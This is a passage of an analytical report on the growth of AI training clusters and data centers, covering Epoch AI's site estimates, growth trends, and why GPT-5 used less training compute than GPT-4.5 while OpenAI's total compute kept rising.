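The number of chips and their peak speed then give the total in H100-equivalents. If the owner hasn't disclosed which chips it uses, Epoch AI infers the type from estimates of which companies own which chips, assuming that a chip goes into use about three months after it is sold. Epoch AI measures speed in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 reaches about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. The earlier examples use the 16-bit figure of 10^15, so two sources that use different precisions can differ by a factor of two on the FLOP per second of the same machine.

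Disclosed chip counts are better evidence, though they differ slightly between sources. For Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's two Memphis sites, xAI's *Our gigafactory* lists 180,000 H100s in a single cluster. Epoch AI, using posts by Elon Musk, counts 150,000 H100s, 50,000 of the similar H200s and 30,000 newer B200s. Anthropic put the total at more than 220,000 chips when it rented the site.

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. The cooling model can be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. They once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model is also hard to apply to Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external fans. Combining several kinds of evidence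 helps. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Dates are uncertain too. *xAI's Colossus 2*, by the research company SemiAnalysis, warns alongside a chart that chips start running some time after the data center is ready. SemiAnalysis also sells a rival model of the industry that tracks 5,000 facilities, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026).

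Announced plans are much weaker evidence than buildings. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 megawatts, and that only half of those will reach their planned power. Epoch AI avoids most of this problem by including only sites where construction has started and completion looks likely.

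The database began in late 2025 with 13 US sites and about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By December 3, 2026, it covered an estimated 46 percent (range 30 to 79 percent). Missing small sites don't affect the record for the largest site, but a missing site larger than any in the database would.

### Chips, speed, megawatts and dollars

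These four measures of size can disagree about which cluster is larger, as Epoch AI's figures for three sites show.

| Site and date | AI chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, July 2025 | 230,000 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9bn |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1bn |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8bn |
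| New Carlisle, October 2026 | | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39.3bn |

In October 2025, Colossus 2 had the same computing power as Colossus 1 with half as many chips and 30 percent less electricity, because all its chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Someone who counted only chips would have thought that xAI, the SpaceX-owned developer that uses the site, was building smaller clusters.

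The ranking of sites also depends on whether size is measured by power or by computing. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gave first place to New Carlisle, the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic. New Carlisle used more power than Colossus 2 but did about a quarter less computing, because Amazon's own chips do less per watt. A later estimate of 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2 put it first on both measures.

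Epoch AI calculates its dollar figures by multiplying IT power by a constant $38 billion per gigawatt, so they are not independent evidence of spending. Of the $38 billion, $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utilities. If Nvidia cut its prices by a fifth, the estimated cost of a site would stay the same. The justification for the constant is that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. If that continues, megawatts track investment more closely than H100-equivalents do, because H100-equivalents also rise whenever chips become more efficient.

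### Growth from 2019 to 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) contains the longest record of cluster growth. The researchers gathered public data on 501 machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each machine had to be on one campus, use chips suited to AI and reach at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine at the time. The researchers kept 389 confirmed, well-documented machines and fitted exponential trends to the 57 that ranked in the top ten when they began operating.

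| Measure | Growth per year | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Power | 2.0× | |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | |

The computing speed of the largest clusters doubled every nine months, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, close to the 2.4 times implied by Epoch AI's data on released models. The agreement is reassuring, although the two datasets share some machines. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending on hardware accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in speed, and more speed per dollar accounts for the rest.

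The performance of the largest cluster grew more slowly than that of the top ten. In January 2019 the largest was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus 1, with 200,000 chips and over 50 times the performance, a growth rate of about 1.9 times a year. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that may have stayed the largest until 2021, though they couldn't rule out gaps in their data. If those machines did stay the largest, the top performance barely changed for about three years while the top-ten trend kept rising. Those early machines did mostly scientific research, so they are weak evidence of companies' plans.

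Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and about half of the machines behind the 25 largest training runs.

### Records since August 2024

In June 2026, Epoch AI looked only at the largest data center at each date, starting in August 2024, when the AI boom began to produce finished sites. The record size rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio in May 2026. Colossus 1, New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta each held the record at times in between. Epoch AI fitted a line to ten record points and estimated growth of 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months.

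The line is fitted to only ten points from less than two years, and each is an estimate. For record sites, Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, and its dates within three months, 80 percent of the time. To measure the effect of these errors, it randomly shifted the dates and capacities, reselected the record sites and refitted the line 1,000 times. The middle 90 percent of the growth rates ran from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, so the doubling time could be anywhere from five to ten months.

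The estimates of 2.5 and 3.3 times a year do not establish that growth accelerated. The lower figure lies inside the simulated range, and the estimates are based on different data, one on the top ten machines over six years and the other on the single largest site during a boom.

Epoch AI ran the same analysis for electrical power in September 2026. From six record points, it estimated that power at the largest site grew 2.3 times a year (90 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 2.7), doubling every ten months. Computing power grew 3.3 times a year, which suggests that computing power per megawatt at the largest site rose by about 1.4 times a year. If the cost per watt is constant, the capital invested in the largest site grew 2.3 times a year, much more slowly than its computing power.

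This gap could mislead a forecaster in either direction. If chips stopped improving for a year, growth in H100-equivalents would drop from 3.3 to 2.3 times, even if companies kept raising their spending on the largest site as fast as before. If spending stopped growing but chips kept improving, the largest site would still be 1.4 times as powerful as the year before and would keep breaking records.

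The record for largest cluster also depends on only one company at a time. If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had halted construction in mid-2026 and only SpaceX had continued, the record in November would have been the same. The top-ten method of Pilz and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem because several companies would have to keep building to sustain the trend.

### The plateau in 2026 and 2027

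In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July and no clearly larger cluster to follow until the second half of 2027. It expected Google's Goodnight site in Texas to set the next record in October 2027, with 2.0 million H100-equivalents. After that, a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the data center company QTS, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, both much larger, would bring the record back toward the trend.

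The table compares the fitted trend with those projections and with Epoch AI's more recent figures, all in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Date | Trend (90 percent range) | Largest site as projected in June 2026 | Later estimate for the same site |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2026 | 0.9 (0.7–1.1) | Colossus 2, 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Mid-November 2026 | 1.4 (1.0–1.8) | Colossus 2, 1.1 | 1.5 |
| July 1, 2027 | 2.9 (2.1–4.0) | Colossus 2, 1.1 | 1.8 |
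| Mid-November 2027 | 4.5 (3.1–6.4) | Cedar Rapids, 3.5 | 2.3 |
| January 1, 2028 | 5.2 (3.6–7.6) | Hyperion, 3.7 | 2.8, but at the end of 2028 |

Under the June projections, the record would have stood for 15 months, almost three times the longest earlier wait in the series. By July 2027, the largest site would have had less than 40 percent of the computing power that the trend predicts, well below the range. Observers could easily have mistaken this for a collapse in investment.

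But the same projections imply almost no change in long-run growth. Cluster size increases 44-fold in 39 months, from 80,000 in August 2024 to 3.5 million in November 2027, or 3.2 times a year. The trend is smooth, but actual size jumps with each new site. The expected wait between sites is therefore ln k / ln r years, the same formula as for the gap between model generations, where k is the increase in size and r is the annual growth factor. The increase from 1.1 million at Colossus 2 to 3.5 million at Cedar Rapids is a factor of 3.2, which takes 11.6 months at 3.3 times a year. Colossus 2 was also about two months ahead of the trend in July 2026, and Cedar Rapids would be two and a half months behind it. Together these account for the whole 16.5-month gap between the two sites.

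A year without a new record is therefore to be expected between the openings of two very large sites. In June 2026, this plateau could already be predicted from construction in progress, so, unlike a missed opening date, it would have provided no new information.

Since then, Colossus 2 has grown sooner than expected, and its 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November matched the trend. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) projects that the site will add a third building and reach 1.8 million in February 2027. The projections now show slower growth at a single site instead of a plateau. Other sites fell behind schedule. New Carlisle reached its next stage in October, four months later than projected, and Prometheus had 770,000 in late November instead of the million projected for October 1.

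The late-2027 rebound, however, now looks much weaker. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a log of changes to the database, records that on October 30 the projection for Cedar Rapids, a future record site, fell almost 40 percent, from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The log lists no change in the site's power. The projection fell because Epoch AI changed its guess about the chips' owner from an unnamed company to Meta, and therefore changed its guess about which chips the site would use.

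Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026) estimates that the site's first three buildings, at 448 megawatts, would hold 510,000 H100-equivalents. The other four, at 685 megawatts, would hold 1.7 million, because Epoch AI assumes that they will use Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which do more than twice as much computing per megawatt. If all seven buildings used the older chips, the site would hold about 1.3 million, fewer than Colossus 2 has today, so it would not set a record.

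Hyperion's delay has a more physical cause. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) ties the site's opening to gas turbines that the local utility, Entergy, expects to finish by the end of 2028, a year after the date in the June study. The site would reach its full capacity of 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029.

If Cedar Rapids opens on time with 2.3 million, it will be about seven months behind the two-year trend and below that trend's 90 percent range. Growth since August 2024 would still average 2.8 times a year, faster than the 2.5 times that Pilz and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, so this would be a slowdown only relative to the two-year trend.

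The power data have a similar problem. In September Epoch AI found that two expansions due by early 2027 would roughly keep pace with the trend, but three record sites projected for 2028 would have only half the power the trend predicts. A fit that allowed the growth rate to change gave growth of 2.3 times a year up to the present and 1.5 times a year afterwards. Epoch AI rightly calls this weak evidence of a slowdown at most. When it varied the six past records within their margins of error, some estimates of past growth were as low as 1.5 times a year. At the lower estimates, all the projected sites would fit an unchanged trend.

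In the fit, past records include every site that analysts have found, while future records include only sites where construction has already begun. SpaceX cleared land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had its first 110,000 chips running there in October, so construction may not yet have begun on a site that will set a record in 2028. Leaving out such sites makes future growth look slower than it will be. Construction delays have the opposite effect, and there is no obvious way to tell which effect is larger.

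### One site, several users

The largest data center is the largest training cluster only if one developer uses all of it for one run. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceX's own AI division, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming tools. How much of the site each one uses is not public. If they split it evenly, each would have about 490,000 H100-equivalents, the same as the largest site in the world had in February 2026.

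Parts of a site can also be used for different work. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Cursor used Colossus 2 for reinforcement learning on its Composer model. It also describes a contract under which Google rents about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX from October 2026 to June 2029. Either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice after the end of 2026. The cluster available to either company could therefore change by about 110,000 chips within a few months, and satellite images would not show the change.

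OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, one of the world's leading models, on at least 100,000 chips, equivalent to at least 250,000 H100s. During its pretraining, in roughly the first half of 2026, the largest data center grew from 470,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Unless OpenAI used far more chips than the stated minimum, its training cluster was about a quarter to half the size of that data center.

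Epoch AI also estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use across all locations, so site boundaries don't affect the figure. This total better reflects each company's resources, but it combines research, training and inference, so it doesn't give the size of a training cluster either.

### One training run, several sites

A training cluster can also span several sites. The simplest way to spread a run across them is to put a full copy of the model at each site and train each copy on different data. After every step, the sites exchange the changes they have calculated, average them and apply the result, so all copies stay identical.

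The connection between the sites determines how well this works. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each change takes two bytes. Each site must then send 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, at every step. If a step otherwise takes 20 seconds, a link of 10 terabits per second adds at most 1.6 seconds, or 8 percent. A link of 1 terabit per second adds up to 16 seconds, or 80 percent. Distance alone matters much less, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about five milliseconds. Developers with slow links can exchange changes less often, but then the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges and may learn less from the same data.

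Epoch AI reported in its June study that clusters joining several campuses were uncommon and had been demonstrated only at smaller scales than the largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to use them more because of power demands. If the trends they identified continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Several sites could each draw part of that power from a different grid.

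If developers move in this direction, the record for a single site could level off while training clusters and investment keep growing. How analysts group buildings would also matter more. Epoch AI estimates that by June 2026 Google had about 380,000 H100-equivalents at three sites in the Omaha area (Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs, Iowa). None was close to the record, but together they had half the capacity of the largest site.

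### Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024, and it was the world's largest AI data center until June 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), its computing capacity reached 276,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025, dropped to 209,000 in September and was back at 276,000 in November.

The site's capacity appeared to fall by a quarter and then recover, but there is no report that anyone removed any chips. A satellite image from September 17 showed that workers had removed some of the air-cooled chillers while large cooling towers were going up, and that a new substation was not yet connected to the building. Epoch AI concluded that the site could support only 268 megawatts instead of 340 and reduced its estimate of the computing power to match.

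Epoch AI also inferred the date of the recovery. The October image still showed construction work, and Epoch AI chose November 7 because the substation was due to start supplying power that fall. The next image, from February 2026, showed the substation connected and the chillers out of use. The dip could therefore have lasted anywhere from one month to more than six.

The more important change came in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reported that the site's mixture of chips made it unsuitable for training Grok, xAI's model, and that Anthropic would use it for inference. This explanation makes technical sense because the chips in a large training run usually have to finish each step together, so the B200s would sit idle until the slower H100s finished. Inference requests are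 independent, so each chip can work at its own speed.

The mixture of chips can't have made training impossible, though. In February 2025, before the B200s arrived, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of the site's chips, and it could have left the newer ones out of later runs. SpaceX also had other reasons to lease the site. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rental income would help with that. Colossus 2 was also about to have four times the capacity, with only Blackwell chips.

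SpaceX quadrupled the size of Colossus 2 between October 2025 and June 2026, even though the Colossus 1 lease looked from outside like the early warning described at the start, in which a developer loses faith in larger training runs and turns its cluster over to inference. The lease gave a competitor the use of every chip in Colossus 1, but Epoch AI's estimate of the site's size was the same before and after. Someone tracking only the site's size would have missed the lease and seen a sharp drop during work on the cooling system.

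## When a new flagship model uses less compute than the last

GPT-5, which OpenAI released as its flagship in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, each earlier whole-number generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. OpenAI's total computing capacity still roughly quadrupled in 2025, so the drop in training compute would have been a misleading sign of an investment slowdown.

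### The two training runs

OpenAI published no compute figure for either model. Epoch AI estimated the hardware used for GPT-4.5 from satellite images of a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, and thinks the training run probably lasted from May to September 2024.

| GPT-4.5 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 40,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| Duration | 90 days | 165 days |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3 |
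| Chips × days | 3.6 million | 16.5 million |
| Training compute at 40 percent utilization | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Cost | $130 million | $1.2 billion |

The first three rows give Epoch AI's 10th and 90th percentiles. I multiplied these to get the other three rows, so the true values are less likely to fall outside those ranges. Even the low compute estimate is six times the compute of GPT-4. The middle of the cost range is about $400 million, which is most of the roughly $500 million that Denain and Wu attribute to all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024.

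The evidence on GPT-5 is more indirect. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, mainly because OpenAI no longer needed as large a training run to beat GPT-4.5 and didn't have time for one. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-5 did too, it used at most half of the low estimate of GPT-4.5's compute.

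Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the same account of GPT-5, but its author copy-edited the Epoch AI article that it relies on, so it isn't independent confirmation. Analysts also disagree on whether a large model's compute should count toward a smaller model trained on its output. If GPT-5 was trained on text that GPT-4.5 generated, a broad enough definition of training compute would make GPT-5 the larger project.

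The drop was also limited to OpenAI. xAI's Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 FLOP in training, came out in February 2025, and Grok 4 raised the record that July. Forecasters would therefore have seen compute grow steadily through 2025 if they tracked the largest training runs, but stall if they tracked the most capable models.

### Why OpenAI chose a smaller run

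Epoch AI's explanation starts from how little companies used to spend on post-training. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million and, with methods researchers found around September 2024, improve the model at least as much.

When pretraining costs a hundred times as much as the new methods, a developer has little reason to spend more on pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, so a developer could spend $22 million for performance that would otherwise cost $202 million. The saving depends on the benchmark, and the estimate relies on limited data.

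OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But with a larger model, each attempt in reinforcement learning takes more time and compute, as do the experiments to find a training recipe that works. OpenAI also needed time to design and collect high-quality tasks and data for this stage.

OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models kept beating its own at programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than an Anthropic model already on sale. Customers had also been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023, and GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at it. So OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

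A run that continued the hundredfold pattern was out of reach anyway. By You's estimate, 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 chips for about three months. OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the time and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. He called tying up that many "pretty irresponsible." He also pointed out that a hundredfold step every two years requires compute to grow tenfold each year. A step every three years still requires it to grow nearly fivefold each year.

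Gains from post-training could not stay cheap. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were scaling this stage tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million stage would grow to $200 million in eight months, and tripling it would then be no cheaper than tripling pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected post-training growth to slow within little more than a year and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

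Although the final training run shrank, OpenAI's research compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. For 2024, OpenAI reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion as that year's share of research costs spread over several years. Epoch AI reached the $5 billion estimate by assuming the costs were spread over two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. If they were spread over four years, the 2024 total was $7 billion and the projected increase was $2 billion instead of $4 billion. Counting experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

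This is close to a direct test of the idea that smaller runs are a sign of a developer's private doubts. OpenAI did doubt, at least for a while, that a much larger pretraining run was the best use of its chips, and it acted on that doubt quickly, as the idea predicts. But it didn't order fewer chips, because it had other uses for them. This is only one case, from a boom in which money was easy to raise, and a company with no other promising use for its chips might have ordered fewer.

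### Smaller models in 2023 and 2024

A reversal also happened in 2024, before GPT-5. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, while its successors GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 200 billion and 400 billion. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have had close to 10 trillion.

The developers hadn't disclosed these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens (word fragments) per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. A model as large as GPT-4 would have been hard to run that fast. Erdil warned that the GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but even at double the estimated size, GPT-4o would be several times smaller than GPT-4.

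The main reason he gave was demand. ChatGPT and GPT-4 attracted far more users than the companies had planned for, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. A developer can make up for the smaller size by training on more data or on the outputs of a larger model (distillation). Researchers had also learned from new experiments that earlier models were too big for the amount of data they were trained on.

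A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses for each token times the number of tokens it trains on, so halving the model's size and quadrupling its data doubles the compute. Meta kept its Llama model at 70 billion parameters from one generation to the next but trained the newer version on much more data.

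Investment kept growing. The capacity of the data centers that OpenAI rents grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The popularity that led OpenAI toward smaller models was also a reason to rent more chips.

### The case against giant clusters

The drop in compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 could still have been the start of a permanent shift to smaller training runs. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), Glenn Lockwood argues that it was. He designed large AI training clusters at Microsoft, where he helped support one of these giant runs, and now works for the data company VAST. He made the argument in a short conference talk in spring 2026 and described it as part fact, part extrapolation and part editorial.

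In Lockwood's account, Microsoft spent billions after GPT-4's success on a much larger machine for its successor. OpenAI used the whole machine to train a huge model, released it in February 2025, and withdrew it from developers by July. Lockwood doesn't name the model, but it is clearly GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, the first reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, had impressed people far more. Lockwood infers that OpenAI trained it on a smaller, older cluster, partly from the lack of any announcement of a second big one. That is thin evidence, but Epoch AI's estimates support him. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at no more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the added reasoning training at no more than 30 percent of that, so the total is at most about half of the low estimate for GPT-4.5.

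He also knows from experience how unpleasant these runs are. The newest chips, network cards and software arrive together and fail in ways nobody has seen before, so highly skilled engineers have to watch the cluster day and night for months. Sometimes a model goes wrong weeks into training and the developer has to throw it away.

Large models are expensive to use. GPT-4.5 launched at 15 times the price per token of GPT-4o. Lockwood reasons that if profit margins were similar and GPT-4o fit on one server with eight chips, GPT-4.5 needed about 120 chips to answer a single request.

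Lockwood writes that companies keep building giant clusters mostly because of sunk cost. Land purchases for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin began in mid-2023, when GPT-4 was new and larger runs looked like the obvious way forward. The site was due for completion in 2026, by which time researchers had found other ways to improve models. Lockwood grants that such sites are still useful, because a job that takes a month on 10,000 chips takes three days on 100,000, at about the same cost, and the developer learns much sooner whether the model works. But he thinks it's unclear whether anyone can justify a further generation of even larger clusters.

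His own data on a couple of dozen production runs show developers training moderately sized models on moderately sized clusters for hours or days. He doesn't say whose runs they were. Fewer than ten companies train the largest models, each perhaps once or twice a year, so a sample this small could easily include none of those runs.

Investment may not fall even if Lockwood is right about clusters. He argues against joining hundreds of thousands of chips for one run, not against buying them. A developer could put the same chips into ten separate clusters, which Lockwood says would be easier and cheaper to build. Suppliers of long-distance networking would lose business, but chip sales might not change. The size of the largest training cluster would then be a misleading sign of investment, because it would stop growing while spending continued.

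### The models of 2026

When Lockwood published his talk in May 2026, OpenAI was probably in the middle of training GPT-6 Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice president for research at OpenAI, said the company used those chips for pretraining. OpenAI therefore didn't reach that number by adding up chips that separately ran the model during reinforcement learning, which would have made it misleading.

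The best available compute estimates for recent flagships vary widely in quality. The GPT-6 Astra estimate, like the one for GPT-4.5, assumes 40 percent utilization. At 30 percent, the GPT-6 Astra estimate would be about 1.2 × 10^27.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2–5.7 × 10^26 | Estimated chips and duration |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Indirect evidence |
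| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | About 1.3 × 10^27 | An outsider's inference |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 1.6 × 10^27 | Disclosed minimum of chips, estimated duration |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | No usable estimate | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | No usable estimate | |

Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 came true. Its training can be compared with GPT-4.5's in H100-days, without an estimate in FLOP. The 100,000 Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, so 180 days of pretraining comes to about 45 million H100-days. GPT-4.5 took between 3.6 and 16.5 million. OpenAI would have had to finish pretraining in under 66 days to use less than the high figure. OpenAI also called Astra its largest training run ever, a claim that covers GPT-4.5.

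The Mythos 5 figure comes from Vladimir Nesov, an outside analyst who inferred it from the hardware leading companies probably had in late 2025. He assumes 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's chips, running for three months at 40 percent utilization. He also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips run twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic used for the other rows. With 16-bit arithmetic, his estimate would be about 6 × 10^26, well under half the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

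Nesov's estimate also can't help test whether training runs follow investment, because he derives it from a company's computing capacity by assuming that a certain part went to the largest run. If Anthropic had given the run half as many chips, his method would have produced the same number. The estimate is still a reasonable guess at how much compute Anthropic could have used.

The version numbers of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are almost the only evidence of how much compute their training used. If each is an update of the same base model as its predecessor, its total training compute includes all of that base model's pretraining plus some further post-training, so it is slightly higher than its predecessor's. If OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra on a new, smaller base model, its total could be far lower. GPT-6.2 Astra costs much less to use than GPT-6 Astra, but that could be because it is smaller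 or because it needs fewer tokens per task.

These results fit poorly with Lockwood's argument. A developer that had been through the GPT-4.5 episode chose an even larger run a year later, and PC Gamer reported plans for four times as many chips for whatever follows. Sunk cost can explain why a company finishes a site it began in 2023, but not why it places new orders. In April 2026, Anthropic signed deals with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Those chips may mostly serve users, though, so the deals are better evidence of investment than of giant training runs.

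His point about the cost of using large models has also weakened. GPT-4.5 was priced at about $150 per million output tokens, 15 times GPT-4o's $10. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a price of $50 for the new model. This comparison is rough because prices include a profit margin that outsiders don't know. Nvidia's current racks also connect 72 chips closely enough to share one large model, while the older servers connected eight.

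Lockwood has a better case on whether the larger run was worth it. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 60.9 for GPT-5.6 and 65.7 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. It did much better than GPT-5.6 on other tests, scoring 57.9 percent against 37.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and 41.4 against 18.1 on AutomationBench, which tests professional tasks. OpenAI changed its pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment methods at the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the extra compute.

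### How a company divides its compute

The GPT-5 episode follows a simple relation:

compute of a run = company's total compute × share given to the run

The growth in compute for the final training run therefore equals the growth in the company's total compute multiplied by the change in the run's share of that total. If total compute triples in a year while the share falls to a quarter of what it was, the final run uses 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 times as much compute as before.

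| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute (10^26 FLOP) | 10 | 30 |
| Share for the final run | 20% | 5% |
| Final run (10^26 FLOP) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Everything else (10^26 FLOP) | 8 | 28.5 |

The final run shrinks by a quarter while the compute for everything else grows more than threefold. If the company then buys no chips in year 3 but again devotes 20 percent of its compute to the final run, that run would reach 6 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the size of the previous one. Because final runs take such a small share of compute, a company can make them much larger even after it stops buying chips.

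Year 2 in the table is close to what OpenAI did. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If growth was smooth, the total roughly tripled between July 2024, the middle of GPT-4.5's training run, and the spring of 2025, when OpenAI was probably training GPT-5. A smaller run for GPT-5 means its share of the total fell to less than about a third of GPT-4.5's.

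The same figures extend to GPT-6 Astra if OpenAI's total kept growing fourfold a year in 2026, as Epoch AI expected. The GPT-4.5 column uses the midpoints of the ranges for its cluster size and duration.

| | GPT-4.5, mid-2024 | GPT-6 Astra, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total (H100-equivalents) | 210,000 | 2.5 million | 12× |
| Training cluster (H100-equivalents) | 63,000 | 250,000 | 4× |
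| Cluster's share of the total | 30% | 10% | 0.33× |
| Duration | 122 days | 180 days | 1.5× |
| Run (H100-days) | 7.7 million | 45 million | 6× |

Astra, OpenAI's largest training run, used perhaps a tenth of the company's chips, while GPT-4.5 used about 30 percent (roughly 20 to 50). OpenAI's largest run grew about 2.7 times a year, and its total capacity grew about 4 times a year. The chip count for Astra is a minimum, so the real gap is probably smaller. But an observer who saw only OpenAI's training clusters would have concluded that its capacity had grown fourfold in 21 months, when it had grown about twelvefold.

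Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, with $5 billion for research and training and $1.8 billion for inference. Final training runs made up about 7 percent of the total. These figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

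Inference seems to have taken a larger share of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. Press reports put that spending at $16 billion. If $9 billion of it went to research, as projected, research's share fell from 74 percent to 56 percent even though its budget grew. The remaining 44 percent matches an estimate of inference's share that Transformer cites, though both figures may come from the same source.

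Developers also use large clusters for much more than final training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. A developer can use such a site for one enormous run or for dozens of experiments, and outsiders can't tell which.

Each company, likewise, has only part of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The industry had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take months to install, so Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running. The three labs therefore had 20 to 30 percent of the running total. Even with the labs inside Google and Meta, the share was probably below half. Much of the remainder goes to recommending posts and advertisements,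 to smaller AI companies and to cloud customers.

The labs can therefore increase their compute faster than the industry for some years by taking a larger share of the total. If OpenAI and Anthropic have 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years. If the world's annual growth slowed from threefold to twofold, the two labs could still quadruple their compute for a year by going from 20 to 40 percent. Their training runs would not show the slowdown, even though it had already reached chip makers.

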